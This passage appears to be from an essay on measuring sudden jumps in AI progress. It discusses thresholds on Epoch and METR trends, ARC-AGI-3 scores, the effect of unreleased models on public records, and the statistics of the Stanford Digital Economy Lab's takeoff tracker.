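When progress is already fast, a jump equal to ten years of it has to be very large. On Epoch AI's index, at 14 points a year, such a jump would be more than 140 points. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and one of the weakest models in the table, a small 2023 chatbot that scored 54, is only 113 points. On METR's measure, ten years at the older doubling time is almost 19 doublings, so a model that could do one-hour tasks would have to be followed by one that could do tasks of about 200 working years.

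Farmer and Lafond's data show that the same threshold is generally harder to reach for technologies that improve quickly. In their sample, the size of a typical yearly shock is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. For a technology that improves by 1% a year, a typical shock equals 2.8 years of progress, so a ten-year jump is 3.6 times the size of a typical shock. At 50% a year, a typical shock equals only 0.8 years of progress, so a ten-year jump is more than 12 times its size. This may help explain why some of AI Impacts' largest jumps come from measures that had barely changed for centuries, such as the height of the tallest structure.

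One alternative is to compare each gain with the usual variation in the same series, as Farmer and Lafond do with their forecast errors. This makes slow and fast technologies comparable, but it requires a record long enough to estimate the usual variation, and AI doesn't have one yet.

Calendar years are still a sensible unit for measuring how much warning time people lose, but a ten-year threshold is too long for that purpose. Davidson's median estimate for a whole capability takeoff was about three years, so a jump of two years could remove most of the time available to respond without coming close to the threshold. A forecaster who cares about warning time should base the threshold on how long a response takes.

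Progress on a single test can look much more sudden. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best AI score was 0.5% when it was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 63% in September. The September score came only about three months earlier than it would have at the March-to-July rate. The July score can't be compared with an earlier trend because the test had none.

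This kind of rise comes partly from how people design tests. A test that existing models already pass is of little use, so designers choose tasks that AI does badly, and scores start near zero. The September score also depended on the software that connected the model to the puzzles. With context-management features designed by OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the same day. The foundation uses the 63% score to compare it with other models. A chart that mixed the two setups would show a 37-point jump with no change in the model.

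All these records leave out models that laboratories have built but not released. According to Globaia, METR assessed AI research at Anthropic in October 2026 and gave a higher estimate of recent progress than Anthropic had published, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If laboratories wait longer to release their best systems, public scores will rise later and more suddenly than the underlying ability does.

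### A fixed rule for economic data

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Takeoff Tracker* applies the same approach to the impact of AI. It follows 12 economic measures, such as productivity growth and electricity generation. For each one, the lab fits a model to data from before 2020, usually starting in 1997, and simulates what could have happened after that without a takeoff. A recent value higher than 95% of the simulations counts as strong evidence of a takeoff, and one between the 80th and 95th percentiles counts as mild evidence.

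In June 2026, two measures showed strong evidence, three showed mild evidence, and seven, including growth in output and productivity, were neutral. The lab concluded that there was no decisive evidence of a takeoff. With 12 measures, chance alone would produce 0.6 strong results on average. If the measures were independent, chance would produce two or more strong results about 12% of the time.

The two strong results are also less relevant to AI than they sound. Both measures, the share of income that goes to owners of capital and the share of business assets made up of software and research, were already rising before 2020. The lab deliberately compares recent values with the trend's 2010 level, so a measure that merely continues its old rise can count as evidence. A second comparison, with the trend extended to the present, would show whether either rise had sped up.

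The neutral results for output and productivity can't yet distinguish a slow takeoff from a fast one that hasn't reached the economy, because most accounts of either would have predicted neutral results for 2026. The tracker will be a better test if people who disagree about takeoff speed write down now what they expect it to show in 2028 or 2030.
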